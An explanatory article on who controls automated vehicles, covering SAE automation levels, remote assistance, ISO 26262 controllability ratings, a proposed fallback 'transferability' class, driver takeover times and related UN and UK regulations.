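# Human control, remote control and predictability of automated vehicles, and their effect on the user's agency

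## Who can control an automated vehicle

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle whose own hardware and software can do some or all of the driving for a sustained period. The term covers both a family car that holds its lane on a motorway while its owner watches the road and a taxi that arrives with nobody inside. Trials began in the 1950s. Waymo, a subsidiary of the American company Alphabet, opened the first driverless taxi service in 2020, and as of late 2026 such taxis carry paying riders in the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates.

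In an ordinary car, one person steers, brakes, picks the route and is responsible for the result. In an automated vehicle, software takes over some of this work. Passengers with an app, workers at screens in a distant office, the company that runs the fleet and state agencies that can close roads to the vehicle all gain new ways to affect it. How much influence each has depends largely on what the software does and who has to step in when it no longer can.

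### The driving task and its limits

Most of the vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016. SAE is an association of engineers, and J3016 describes systems but sets no requirements for them. ISO's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) is technically the same text, and ISO lists it as due for revision.

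SAE calls the work of driving the dynamic driving task. It covers everything a driver does from moment to moment in traffic: steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road and responding to what happens there, planning manoeuvres, and signalling with lights or horn. Choosing the destination and departure time is not part of it, so the person who ordered the trip can still make those choices when a system does all the driving.

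No system on the road can drive everywhere. Each has an operational design domain, the set of conditions its makers designed it for, such as fair weather, low-speed traffic and a freeway with good lane markings, or a single military base in daylight at up to 25 mph. Only some of these limits are easy to see from the seat. SAE gives the example of a feature that needs visible lane lines. It handles a short faded stretch by following its map and the car ahead, but on a longer one it prompts the human to take over, though the two stretches may look much alike to the person in the car.

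When the system fails or is about to leave its domain, someone or something must either continue driving or bring the vehicle to a safe stop. This response is called the fallback. FAME's *Dynamic driving task fallback* (2024), an entry in a European taxonomy, gives much the same definition as the current consensus.

### The levels, sorted by who must act

SAE's automation levels run from 0 to 5, and the most useful way to compare them on control is by who or what must respond when the automation fails or reaches its limits, which is called the fallback.

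At Levels 0, 1 and 2, the driver must act at once. A Level 1 feature handles either steering or speed, and a Level 2 feature handles both, but the driver still watches the road and deals with whatever the feature misses. The driver may not get a warning. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the SAE committee, told SAE International (2021) that General Motors' Super Cruise, a hands-free Level 2 system, does not guarantee one, which is why a camera checks that the driver is paying attention. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language explanation of the standard, summarizes the rule as "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving".

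At Level 3 the system performs the entire driving task, and the person in the driver's seat may attend to other things but must be ready to take over. The system issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds while the person gets ready. Wendling added that the vehicle must handle emergencies itself, because it makes no sense to hand one to a person who has not been watching. Some Level 3 systems can also pull over by themselves when a shoulder is free, but they may be unable to do so on a bridge without one. A feature that cannot guarantee a safe stop throughout its domain is still classified as Level 3.

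At Level 4 the system also performs the fallback, anywhere within its operational design domain, and the people on board are passengers. At Level 5 the system has no such domain limit and can cope with any road conditions that a human driver could manage. No system had reached Level 5 by late 2025.

An automation level applies to the feature in use at a given moment rather than to the car, so the same person can be a driver on the way to the freeway, a passenger on it and a driver again at the exit. The manufacturer assigns the level according to the feature's design, and SAE notes that an observer cannot derive it from tests. The roles describe what people are expected to do, so a driver who stops watching the road under Level 1 cruise control is still the driver, but a negligent one. Safety engineers use a separate rating, called controllability, for whether people can actually avoid harm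 in time.

A minimal risk manoeuvre is what the vehicle does by itself to reach a safe stop when it cannot continue and nobody takes over. SAE defines its end point, the minimal risk condition, as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. The vehicle may leave the traffic lanes and park, drive back to its depot, or stop where it is. A proposal for United Nations guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, has the vehicle end up fully stopped with the parking brake on, and includes a stop in the lane among the possible outcomes. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) has called the term ambiguous. A car standing in a fast lane can meet the definition, so "minimal" overstates how safe the condition has to be.

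### Four channels of control

People can reach an automated vehicle through four channels, which differ in scope and even more in speed.

| Channel | What it can command | How quickly | Can the vehicle refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver at the wheel | Steering and speed; switching the automation on and off | At once at Levels 1 to 3 | Not at Levels 1 to 3. At Levels 4 and 5 the system may delay the handover |
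| Passenger without a wheel | Destination and departure; a request to stop or to end automated driving | A stop takes as long as the system needs to carry it out safely | It may delay ending automated driving, and the service may reject a destination |
| Remote staff | In remote assistance: information, a new path, a changed task. In remote driving: steering, braking, acceleration | Assistance comes once a person has understood the problem. Remote driving happens in real time, apart from network latency | Under assistance the vehicle's own system keeps driving. A remote driver can overrule it |
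| Manufacturer, fleet operator or authority | Whether the vehicle runs, on which roads and with what software | From a company's own decision to pause, to days for an official order | It has no right to, but it may fail to comply |

SAE International describes systems at Levels 1 to 3 as disengaging immediately when the user asks. At Levels 4 and 5, the system may delay the request and stop driving only after it has reached a minimal risk condition or a driver is already driving. Designers may rule out human fallback at these levels to reduce the risk of a crash. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, since a passenger who has been reading for twenty minutes is poorly prepared to take the steering wheel. But it also means that users lose immediate control at the same level at which they lose the duty to exercise it. At Level 4, they can still request a stop, but the system controls how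 the vehicle carries it out.

A passenger's choice of destination is limited. The Turkish news site Mynet's *Robot Taksiler Nerelerde Yaygın?* (2026) reports that a rider who enters an airport or an out-of-town address may get only a notice that it is outside the service area. Some operators also keep their cars off freeways or away from difficult left turns at first, so a trip can take a few minutes longer than with a human driver.

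A vehicle's SAE level can depend on how remote staff intervene, even if its hardware stays the same. In the SAE International interview, Wendling described a driverless car stuck behind a double-parked vehicle, which it can pass only by crossing a double yellow line. If a person in the operations centre steers the car round with a joystick, that is remote driving, and the car counts as Level 3. If the person sends instructions and the car makes the manoeuvre itself, that is remote assistance, and the car counts as Level 4, though a passenger might see no difference.

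Manufacturers, operators and authorities mostly act on the fleet as a whole, and an authority's orders reach the cars through the company that runs them. In California, three Waymo taxis drove into a construction zone on 5 November 2026, and the next day another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. Although six days is quick for a regulator, it is too slow to protect a road worker who is already in front of a car. An earlier restriction had not prevented the new incidents, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

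The patrol officers on the freeway were also giving a command, which was far more urgent. SAE does not count a police officer who shouts instructions through a loudspeaker as a remote driver, because the officer only creates conditions that the vehicle has to sense. Such an order takes effect immediately, but only if the software recognises it.

### What is on the road in late 2026

Drivers of privately owned cars with Level 2 features, such as Super Cruise and Tesla's driver-support systems, keep their full channel of control, and the manufacturer can also have one through software updates. Level 3 is rare. Mercedes-Benz offered a Level 3 feature for motorway traffic jams until January 2026, then withdrew it in favour of a planned Level 2 one. Driverless taxis have no driver's channel for the rider and depend on the other three. Waymo is the largest American operator. *Waymo pauses all US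 freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists 13 operating areas, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) lists 15 cities, and the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports more than 1,000 of its cars in Los Angeles alone. Tesla had 42 autonomous vehicles registered in Texas in May and more than 1,500 in November, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026). They include the Cybercab, a two-seater without steering wheel or pedals, which carries the public in Austin and Dallas, according to Asianet Newsable's *Zero To Sixty*. Amazon's Zoox runs a taxi without steering wheel or pedals in Las Vegas and San Francisco (Black Engineer, *Robotaxi Service Expansion*). Outside the United States, Mynet lists Baidu's Apollo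 Go, Pony.ai and WeRide in Chinese cities and in the Gulf, and notes that the industry's remote staff direct cars that get stuck.

### Three meanings of agency

It is tempting to conclude that a rider in a Cybercab has no agency and a driver with Super Cruise has nearly all of it. That depends on what the word means. Yu, Frank and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Vehicles for Human-Centered Mobility*, trace it to the Latin *agere*, to act, and summarise two traditions. Philosophers tie agency to acting for reasons, weighing alternatives and being responsible. Psychologists study the mechanisms behind it, such as forethought, self-regulation and a person's belief in her own ability to act. For someone in an automated vehicle, three things need separating:

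- actual influence, the power to change what the vehicle does;
- the sense of agency, the feeling of causing and controlling what happens;
- freedom to pursue one's own ends, such as getting to work or visiting a friend.

User agency in the strict sense is actual influence that serves the user's own aims. Users can feel that they have agency without having this influence, and they can gain freedom while losing influence over the vehicle.

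Suppose a woman in Los Angeles whose eyesight does not allow her to drive orders a Waymo to her sister's house across the city, at ten in the evening in late November 2026. She chooses the destination and the time, but she cannot steer or brake, and she had no part in the decision to keep the car off the freeway. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* notes that the pause could change routes, the length of rides and their cost, so her trip may take longer and cost more. Halfway there, the car stops behind a delivery van, a remote assistant sends it a new path, and it moves on. She may never learn that anyone helped. She has little influence on the car throughout the ride, but she gains a great deal from it, because without it she might have stayed at home.

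How much control a passenger feels is harder to guess. They may feel in charge because they called a car and it came, or powerless because it stopped and they could not tell why. The feeling can also change within seconds. Elliot Slade and his fiancée had freely chosen to ride in a Waymo in May 2026, but that choice did not help them when the car drove through a freeway construction zone with police behind it. Slade told CBS News that the car sped up and that he thought they were going to die.

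If her brother drove the same route in his own car with a Level 2 system, he could brake or steer whenever he liked, which is more influence than she will have at any point in the evening. But he would have to watch the road all the way, and the system could only take him places he could have driven to himself.

Yu and colleagues draw an analogy with assistive technology, which lets people with little physical control exercise agency through eye gaze or gesture, provided that they can form intentions and have them carried out. This partly answers the objection that being carried somewhere is a service and has little to do with agency. They make the comparison in passing, in a paper about the agency of vehicles, and it is not evidence about how riders fare, but its condition is still useful for thinking about them. A rider's choice of destination meets the condition when the car takes her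 there, while her wish to get out meets it only if the car stops soon enough, and somewhere she can safely open the door.

A regulator or an operator can also take away part of a user's freedom between one trip and the next, and buying the vehicle would not change that much. Asianet Newsable reports that Tesla has invited a few customers near Austin to buy a Cybercab for $29,990, with a $299 monthly subscription for the automation and strict rules against modification or resale. The car has no steering wheel or pedals, so the owner cannot drive it without the automation.

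## How engineers rate whether a hazard can be controlled

If a Cybercab's steering software fails, the owner has no brake pedal to press. Most cars have a driver who may be able to prevent harm, and engineers count on that driver when they decide how dependable the electronics must be. Their method comes from ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), a series of standards usually called ISO 26262. One of its three ratings, controllability, is a rough estimate of how much a person can still do in an emergency.

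ISO 26262 deals with electrical and electronic systems that malfunction. It defines harm as physical injury to people, and *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that this excludes damage to property. A companion standard, ISO 21448 or SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), covers systems that work as designed but are still dangerous. TNO (2025), a Dutch research organisation, gives the example of a camera system that cannot pick out objects in heavy fog, although nothing in it is broken. If the Waymo taxis that entered the Californian construction zone misjudged the scene without malfunctioning, SOTIF would cover the error.

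### From a hazard to an integrity level

Engineers start with a way a system could go wrong and list the situations where this might happen. Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) did this for NHTSA, the American road safety agency, in *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*. They studied a generic system that keeps a car in the middle of its lane, and drew up 48 situations from the car's speed, the type of road, the presence of pedestrians and whether the driver was manoeuvring. They then rated three things for each hazard.

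Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). One method ISO offers assigns S3 when there is more than a 10% chance of an injury in the top two grades of the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which doctors use to grade injuries.

Exposure, rated from E0 to E4, describes how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous, not how often the fault occurs. Becker and colleagues chose E4 for situations that take up more than 10% of a car's operating time.

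Controllability runs from C0 to C3. It describes how likely the people involved are to avoid the harm by acting in time.

Together the three ratings determine the automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL. There are four levels, from A, the least demanding, to D, the most demanding. Below A, a manufacturer needs only its ordinary quality management. ISO sets the levels out in a table, but *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives a shortcut, which is to add up the three class numbers:

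- a sum of 10 means ASIL D;
- 9 means ASIL C;
- 8 means ASIL B;
- 7 means ASIL A;
- 6 or less, or a zero on any of the three scales, means no ASIL.

The same hazard can be rated differently in different situations, and engineers must use the worst rating. A higher level requires more work. For example, for software that must handle errors, ISO highly recommends graceful degradation at ASIL C, which means keeping essential functions running while giving up others. At ASIL D, the software would also need independent parallel redundancy, according to *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017). *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists some failures by level: some cases of a car steering itself are ASIL D, failed brake lights are ASIL B, and the loss of the rear lights on both sides is ASIL A.

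### The same fault in four classes

Suppose a lane-centering system steers too hard at 80 km/h on a road with no central divider, and the car heads for the oncoming lane. Becker and colleagues rated this kind of event S3, because a head-on collision can kill, and E4, because cars spend a lot of time on such roads. The two ratings add up to seven points before engineers consider whether the driver can control the car.

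| Class | ISO's wording | Usual threshold | Sum for this fault | Required level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | None | Does not apply | No ASIL |
| C1 | Simply controllable | At least 99% of drivers avoid harm | 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 | ASIL B |
| C2 | Normally controllable | At least 90%, but fewer than 99% | 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 | ASIL C |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Fewer than 90% | 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 | ASIL D |

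The thresholds are guidance. ISO labels its annex on hazard analysis "informative", which means that it contains no requirements.

For the same fault, road and speed, a system needs ASIL B if one driver in 200 fails to correct the car, ASIL C if one in 20 fails, and ASIL D if one in five fails. A manufacturer can therefore lower the required level by making the fault easier for drivers to handle. For instance, it can limit the force with which the system turns the wheel, so that a driver with a firm grip can overpower it.

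Becker and colleagues assigned ASIL D to excessive steering at every automation level, even with an attentive driver. They rated the other four hazards they identified, which included too little steering and a sudden system shutdown, ASIL B at Level 1 and at Level 2 with an engaged driver, but ASIL D at Level 2 with a driver who was not engaged. They considered the inattentive driver separately because drivers were known to misuse Level 2 systems, and because estimates of how long a distracted person needs to respond ranged from 0.7 seconds for a first steering response to about ten seconds for full attention.

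Controllability also depends on which controls the driver can still use. A swerve caused by a brake fault may get a lower ASIL than one caused by a steering fault, because the driver can still steer after a brake fault.

### Counting drivers

Deciding which class a fault belongs in is the difficult part. *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) describes controllability as the probability that a representative driver keeps or regains control, or that other road users prevent the accident. In practice, experienced test drivers may judge this, using statistics to help. *Agonising Over ASILS* (2018), by engineers at the electric motor maker Protean Electric, complains that ISO gives examples of driving situations and reactions that would avoid harm, but is less clear about how to build evidence for a particular class.

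Engineers can also test ordinary drivers in a simulator or on a closed track. They trigger the fault without warning and check the result against a criterion set in advance, such as whether the car stayed out of the oncoming lane. The fault must surprise the driver, so each person provides only one really useful result. European carmakers have worked on common guidance for such questions since the three RESPONSE projects of 1998 to 2008. Their later guide, *Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions* (Cao, Griffon and colleagues, 2021), treats controllability together with customer clinics, which are trials with ordinary users.

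Suppose 20 people take the test and all 20 cope. This sounds like proof that almost everyone can handle the fault, but it is much weaker than that. If the true share of drivers who can cope is *p*, the chance that all 20 succeed is *p* to the power 20. For a true share of 85%, that is

0.85^20 ≈ 0.04.

If 85% of drivers could cope with a fault, all 20 drivers in a test would succeed only about 4% of the time, and less often if the share were lower. After a perfect result, engineers can therefore reject a true share of 85% or less at the 95% confidence level. They cannot reject 90%, because a share of exactly 90% would produce a perfect result about 12% of the time (0.90^20 ≈ 0.12). By this standard, 20 successes out of 20 are not enough to show that a fault belongs in C2.

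To find the number of drivers needed, one looks for the smallest *n* at which *p* to the power *n* falls to 0.05 or below:

- for 90%, the threshold for C2, it takes 29 drivers without a single failure;
- for 99%, the threshold for C1, it takes 299 drivers without a single failure.

If the test allows one failure, the engineers need 46 drivers instead of 29 to show that 90% of drivers can cope. The test for C1 is also hard to pass, even when the car deserves to pass it. If 99.5% of all drivers could cope, comfortably above the threshold, a group of 299 would still include at least one failure more than three times out of four. It is therefore hard to see how a driver test alone could establish C1, which helps explain why expert judgement still plays such a large part.

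The arithmetic also holds only if test drivers resemble drivers on the road. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* describes the driver assumed in the rating as average, suitably trained and in a suitable condition. Many drivers are tired or looking at a phone. TNO notes that SOTIF classes inattention as indirect misuse, because it leaves the driver less able to control the dangerous behaviour but does not cause it. Volunteers who know they are in a driving study probably watch the road more closely than usual, so a test could easily make a fault look more controllable than it is.

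### When nobody is driving

Becker and colleagues found no clear guidance in ISO 26262 on how to rate controllability in automated vehicles, particularly at Levels 4 and 5. They assumed a rating of C3 throughout because some of these vehicles have no steering wheel or pedals. In *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, the rating is expected to rise to C3 generally from Level 3 upwards, since the person on board may be blind or never have learned to drive.

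With controllability fixed at three points, only severity and exposure can affect the result. A fault that could kill someone then needs at least ASIL A even in the rarest situations (E1), and ASIL D in common ones (E4). *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) describes the consequences for a company that builds a driverless vehicle on an existing model. Its engineers have to reanalyse the older parts, because the original designers could assume that a driver would step in if they failed. They also have to duplicate much of the automated driving system so that no single fault can prevent the vehicle from reaching a minimal risk condition, and both tasks make the vehicle more expensive.

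*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* calls controllability "potentially problematic" for vehicles without a crew, which is understandable. Suppose one driverless taxi can steer itself into a lay-by after its main computer fails, while another can only coast down the lane with no working sensors. Both get C3, the worst rating, so the rating doesn't distinguish them. Assuming the worst is still cautious, and a passenger would probably want a strict requirement.

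When engineers rate a hazard under ISO 26262, they deliberately leave out the system's fallback. *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* explains that they assess the system as if it had no internal safety mechanisms, to find out how good those mechanisms need to be. A good fallback counts later, when engineers show how they meet the ASIL.

FAME's *Controllability* (2025) gives the definition from the 2018 edition, which refers to "the persons involved" and can include passengers and people near the vehicle as well as the driver. A cyclist who swerves out of the way contributes to controllability, and in principle a passenger could too. But a passenger in a Level 4 taxi can usually only request a stop, which is little help if a steering fault takes the car out of its lane within a second or two.

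### Rating the vehicle's own fallback

*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary et al., June 2026) proposes that standards bodies consider a rating for what the vehicle can do when there is no driver to help. The rating is not part of any standard. Three of the six authors work at Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck company that belongs to Daimler Truck, but a disclaimer says the views are the authors' own and do not describe their employers' practice. The paper quotes the definition of controllability with only the driver in it, which makes ISO 26262 look more dependent on drivers than it is.

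The new rating, called transferability, describes how well a vehicle can switch from its main driving system to a dedicated fallback and reach a safe state within the fault-tolerant time interval, without creating new dangers for the people inside or outside. That interval is how long a fault can last before it may lead to a hazardous event if no safety mechanism is activated.

The paper is not entirely consistent about what has to happen within that interval. The definition requires the vehicle to have reached its safe state, but some of the example criteria only compare the start of the fallback with the deadline. A car at 100 km/h that brakes at a moderate 3 metres per second squared takes about nine seconds to stop, and some faults become dangerous long before that. If a complete stop had to fit into the interval, very few vehicles could meet the requirement for a steering fault at high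 speed.

Shinde and colleagues want engineers to record 11 items for every demand, meaning each time the vehicle needs its fallback. Five describe the circumstances: the part of the operational design domain, the type of fault, the state of the surroundings, the type of minimal risk manoeuvre and the fault-tolerant time interval. Three record how long the vehicle took to detect the fault, to start the fallback and to reach the minimal risk condition. The other three are the place where it stopped, the estimated success rate and its confidence interval. Engineers can collect this data by deliberately causing faults in a real vehicle or in a simulation that includes the vehicle's actual hardware.

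The result is one of four classes, with T0 as the best:

| Class | What the fallback can do | When it starts | Where the vehicle ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Takes over seamlessly, with full redundancy | Long before the deadline | Consistently at a minimal-risk location |
| T1 | Works reliably, with reduced functions | Before the deadline | On the shoulder or in another safe place |
| T2 | Works in some conditions but not others | Before the deadline | Stopped under control in its lane |
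| T3 | Is missing or often fails | Too late, or at an unknown time | Somewhere unsuitable or undefined |

The class depends on the lower end of the confidence interval, so the arithmetic is the same as in the driver tests. A fallback that succeeds in 20 out of 20 trials is rated as having a success rate of about 86%, not 100%. To show 99.9% at the same level of confidence, engineers would need 2,995 consecutive successes. They can repeat a fault thousands of times on a machine, which they can't do with a human volunteer, who is surprised only the first time.

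Even the best possible class would not give the rider any more influence over a fault. A passenger in a T0 vehicle may be much safer than one in a T3 vehicle, but neither can do anything about the fault.

### What a blocked shoulder changes

A fallback that works on the drawing board may not work on a particular stretch of road. Shinde and colleagues therefore compare the class that the design promises with the class that the evidence supports in a given place and situation. They define the gap as

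ΔT = achievable class − designed class.

Since higher numbers are worse, a positive gap means that the vehicle falls short of its design.

Suppose a driverless car's main computer loses power on a motorway. Its backup computer is meant to notice at once, steer onto the hard shoulder and stop there, and the engineers have rated this design T1. But on one stretch, a row of broken-down lorries blocks the shoulder. The backup computer starts in time but can only brake and stop in the lane, which is T2. The gap between the two ratings is 2 − 1 = 1. According to Shinde and colleagues, the company must then qualify its claim, do more testing or keep the car away from places where the evidence does not support the design.

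Now suppose the stretch lies just after a blind bend, and traffic comes round it at 120 km/h. A car that stops in the lane is likely to be hit from behind. If the engineers consider this secondary risk unacceptable, the class falls to T3 and the gap grows to 2. The claim is then invalid for that situation, and the company must change either the design or the operational design domain.

In SAE's terms, the car may have reached a minimal risk condition on both stretches, but the transferability classes distinguish a car on the shoulder from a car in the path of a lorry. The gap is a cruder measure because it counts every step between classes as equally large, even though the step from T2 to T3 can be the difference between a traffic jam and a fatal crash.

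Problems other than a blocked shoulder can also worsen the controllability rating by a class. Cao and colleagues warned in 2021 that some of the usual sensor information will probably be missing during a minimal risk manoeuvre, because the vehicle needs the manoeuvre when the driving function has reached its limits. In their code of practice, they ask developers whether the vehicle can perform the manoeuvre in all the conditions of its domain, including when something has failed. Developers can answer yes or no and explain their decision. Shinde and colleagues would also require measurements.

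It is less clear what a company would gain from a good class. Shinde and colleagues combine transferability with a rating of how well other road users can predict the vehicle, and a good combined result corresponds to a lower ASIL in ISO's table. But they insist that the result only supplements the official controllability rating and must not be used to relax an ASIL. One reason is that a fallback could be counted twice. If a backup computer improved the rating from C3 to C1, the requirement for a common and deadly fault would drop from ASIL D to ASIL B. The company could then present the same backup computer as the measure that satisfies ASIL B. Shinde and colleagues forbid this unless the fallback is part of the system's definition from the start and the engineers can justify relying on it during the hazard. For now, the main benefit would be a record that an outside reviewer can check.

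Little evidence supports the proposal so far. The paper reports no trials in which a vehicle was given a transferability class, and nobody has shown that vehicles with better classes cause less harm. The classes still have no agreed numerical boundaries, and Shinde and colleagues say that engineers would have to set these separately for each type of vehicle and each part of its operating domain. They also warn that a class may stop being valid, without any obvious sign, once the vehicle leaves the conditions in which it was tested. A company also can't rely on tests in the simulator where it trained the fallback, because those tests could share the assumptions that caused the mistake. ISO is already revising the 2018 edition of *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, and a draft of the software part is open for comment by member bodies.

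## How a driver takes back control

A controllability rating estimates how many drivers would cope with a fault, but a driver may also have to take the wheel when nothing has broken. The car may be reaching the end of its operational design domain, or the driver may dislike what it is doing. In a takeover, the driver takes over driving from the automation, either at the car's request or on their own initiative. This usually takes a few seconds, and a car at motorway speed travels a long way in that time.

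### From the request to steady driving

Suppose a man is reading a message on his phone while a Level 3 car drives him along a motorway. Roadworks lie ahead, and the system cannot handle them. A chime sounds, a symbol lights up and the seat may vibrate. He then goes through several steps, some of which overlap:

1. He notices the request and looks up at the road.
2. He puts down the phone, takes hold of the wheel and moves a foot to the pedals.
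3. He works out where his lane goes and who is beside him.
4. He decides whether to brake, steer or simply stay in the lane.
5. He acts on that decision.
6. He settles into steady driving.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar sequence. Researchers can measure when the driver's gaze first moves, when the eyes reach the road, when the hands reach the wheel and when the driver intervenes. The most common measure is takeover time, the time from the request (or from the critical event, if there is no request) to the intervention.

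Researchers use different end points when they measure takeover time. Some measure until the driver touches the wheel or presses a button. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) measure until the first conscious input, which usually means that the steering wheel has turned by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved by more than 10%. They prefer this definition because the time people need to reach the controls hardly changes from one situation to another. Grabbing the wheel is close to a reflex and doesn't require understanding the traffic, so a sensor that detects hands on the wheel shows little about whether the driver is ready.

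Drivers take much longer to drive well again than to take over the controls. In *Transition to manual* (2014), a simulator study at the University of Leeds, Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after the automation switched off. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 1.4 km in 40 seconds. Most takeover research measures only the first few seconds of this period. In *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020), Martens and Zhang point out that their own meta-analysis covered takeover time but not driving quality.

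### What makes takeovers slower

Zhang and colleagues combined the results of 129 experiments, which had 4,556 participants in total. Only five of the experiments used a real car. The 520 mean takeover times averaged 2.72 seconds but ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Much of this variation is due to what the researchers asked people to do. In one experiment, people had to brake for a bright red stop sign, which took them 0.87 seconds on average. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown and little reason to hurry.

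Comparisons within the same experiment are more informative, because only one condition changes. The last column converts the differences into distance at 130 km/h.

| Change | Effect on mean takeover time | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a device in the hand | +1.33 s | +48 m |
| Looking at something without holding it | +0.29 s | +10 m |
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s | +49 m |
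| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s | −36 m |
| A request instead of none | −0.58 s | −21 m |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | +1.19 s | +43 m |
| Other traffic instead of an empty road* | +0.49 s | +18 m |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone* | −1.41 s | −51 m |

*Five or fewer studies.

Holding a phone delays a driver more than the message on it does, probably because he has to put the phone down before he can steer. Heavier traffic also slows the return to manual control. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues tabulate, younger drivers with nothing else to do took back control in 2.58 seconds in light traffic, 3.32 in medium traffic and 3.52 in dense traffic. A phone conversation changed the times of younger and older drivers by less than 0.4 seconds. Age had no consistent effect across the studies in the meta-analysis.

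Drivers take back control more slowly after a longer warning because they use the extra time. An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues summarise found mean takeover times of 1.14 seconds with a three-second warning and 3.04 seconds with a seven-second one, an increase of almost half a second for each extra second of warning. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) cites a lower estimate of 0.2 to 0.3 seconds. On either figure, the driver still has at least half of each extra second to check mirrors and choose what to do. A fast takeover after a short warning is not necessarily safer, since people who have to hurry tend to overreact.

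A warning can also come too early. Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles and concluded that takeovers improve when drivers get somewhat more time than they need, but worsen when they get far more. A driver who sees nothing wrong may mistake an early request for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues suggest that the car should predict how long each driver will need and add a buffer, but say this needs more research.

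Designers cannot rely on the average takeover time, because some drivers take much longer. In one experiment, older drivers who were reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their times followed a log-normal distribution, which is common for data with a long tail, about one driver in 20 would need more than 7.8 seconds, and one in 100 would need more than ten. The situation was not urgent, so some of them may have taken their time. But Martens and Zhang also argue that crashes come from the outliers, not the average driver.

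Takeover times measured in the laboratory may also be shorter than those in ordinary driving. In a Delft simulator experiment, *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), the request to take over came between 30 and 60 seconds after the automation had started, whereas a commuter might read for an hour before the first request. People are also about a second faster on their second takeover, and many experiments test each person several times. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers in real cars, reported by four manufacturers. Those drivers were probably professional testers who were watching for trouble, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly a driver using a phone would take over.

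### What the rules require

*UN Regulation No. 157* covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. It took effect in 2021 with a limit of 60 km/h, which an amendment raised to 130 km/h in January 2023. The system must keep driving after it issues a transition demand, the regulation's term for a request to take over, and must intensify the warning within four seconds. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, but it must wait at least ten seconds after the demand unless there is a severe failure.

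At 130 km/h, a car covers 130 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 36.1 metres every second. This gives the following distances:

- during a ten-second warning, about 361 m;
- during a reaction of two to three seconds, about 72 to 108 m;
- during the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, about 98 m, which leaves 263 m of the warning.

If the driver never responds, the car has to stop by itself. The regulation normally limits braking in this manoeuvre to 4 metres per second squared, so stopping adds about 163 m and the whole sequence takes about 524 m. For an event the system can predict, such as a motorway exit, the regulation requires a demand early enough for the car to stop before it gets there. The system therefore needs data on the exit more than half a kilometre ahead, usually from a map. It cannot get that much warning of a crash that has just happened around a bend, and has to brake or swerve by itself if a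 collision is imminent.

The driver must sit in the driver's seat with the belt fastened and remain available to take back control. The system checks for at least two signs of availability within 30 seconds, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement. If it doesn't detect them, it warns the driver and issues a transition demand within 15 more seconds. A driver may therefore watch a film but not sleep. The car's screens must stop the film when the demand begins, though a film on the driver's phone can keep playing.

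*UN Regulation No. 171*, in force since September 2024, covers Level 2 systems. The car has to monitor whether the driver is engaged and warn a driver who looks away for too long. If the driver ignores repeated warnings, the car has to bring itself to a stop. Manufacturers must not mislead customers about what the system can do. The United States does not apply this regulation.

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* protects the "user-in-charge", the person in a position to take over, from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. The user-in-charge still has a driver's other duties, such as insuring the car. If the car issues a transition demand, the protection ends when the time allowed runs out, even if the person has not touched the wheel. The government plans to bring the full scheme into effect in the second half of 2027. If the Leeds results hold on real roads, a user-in-charge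 who takes over after ten seconds could be legally responsible for the driving about half a minute before steering steadily again.

### What counts as an override

An override is a human input that cancels or outweighs what the automation is doing. Drivers can override by steering, braking, accelerating or pressing a button, and the effect depends on the car.

A light pull on the wheel may only move the car within its lane. Ford's BlueCruise, a hands-free Level 2 system, stays on when the driver does this, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). A stronger pull takes the steering away from the system.

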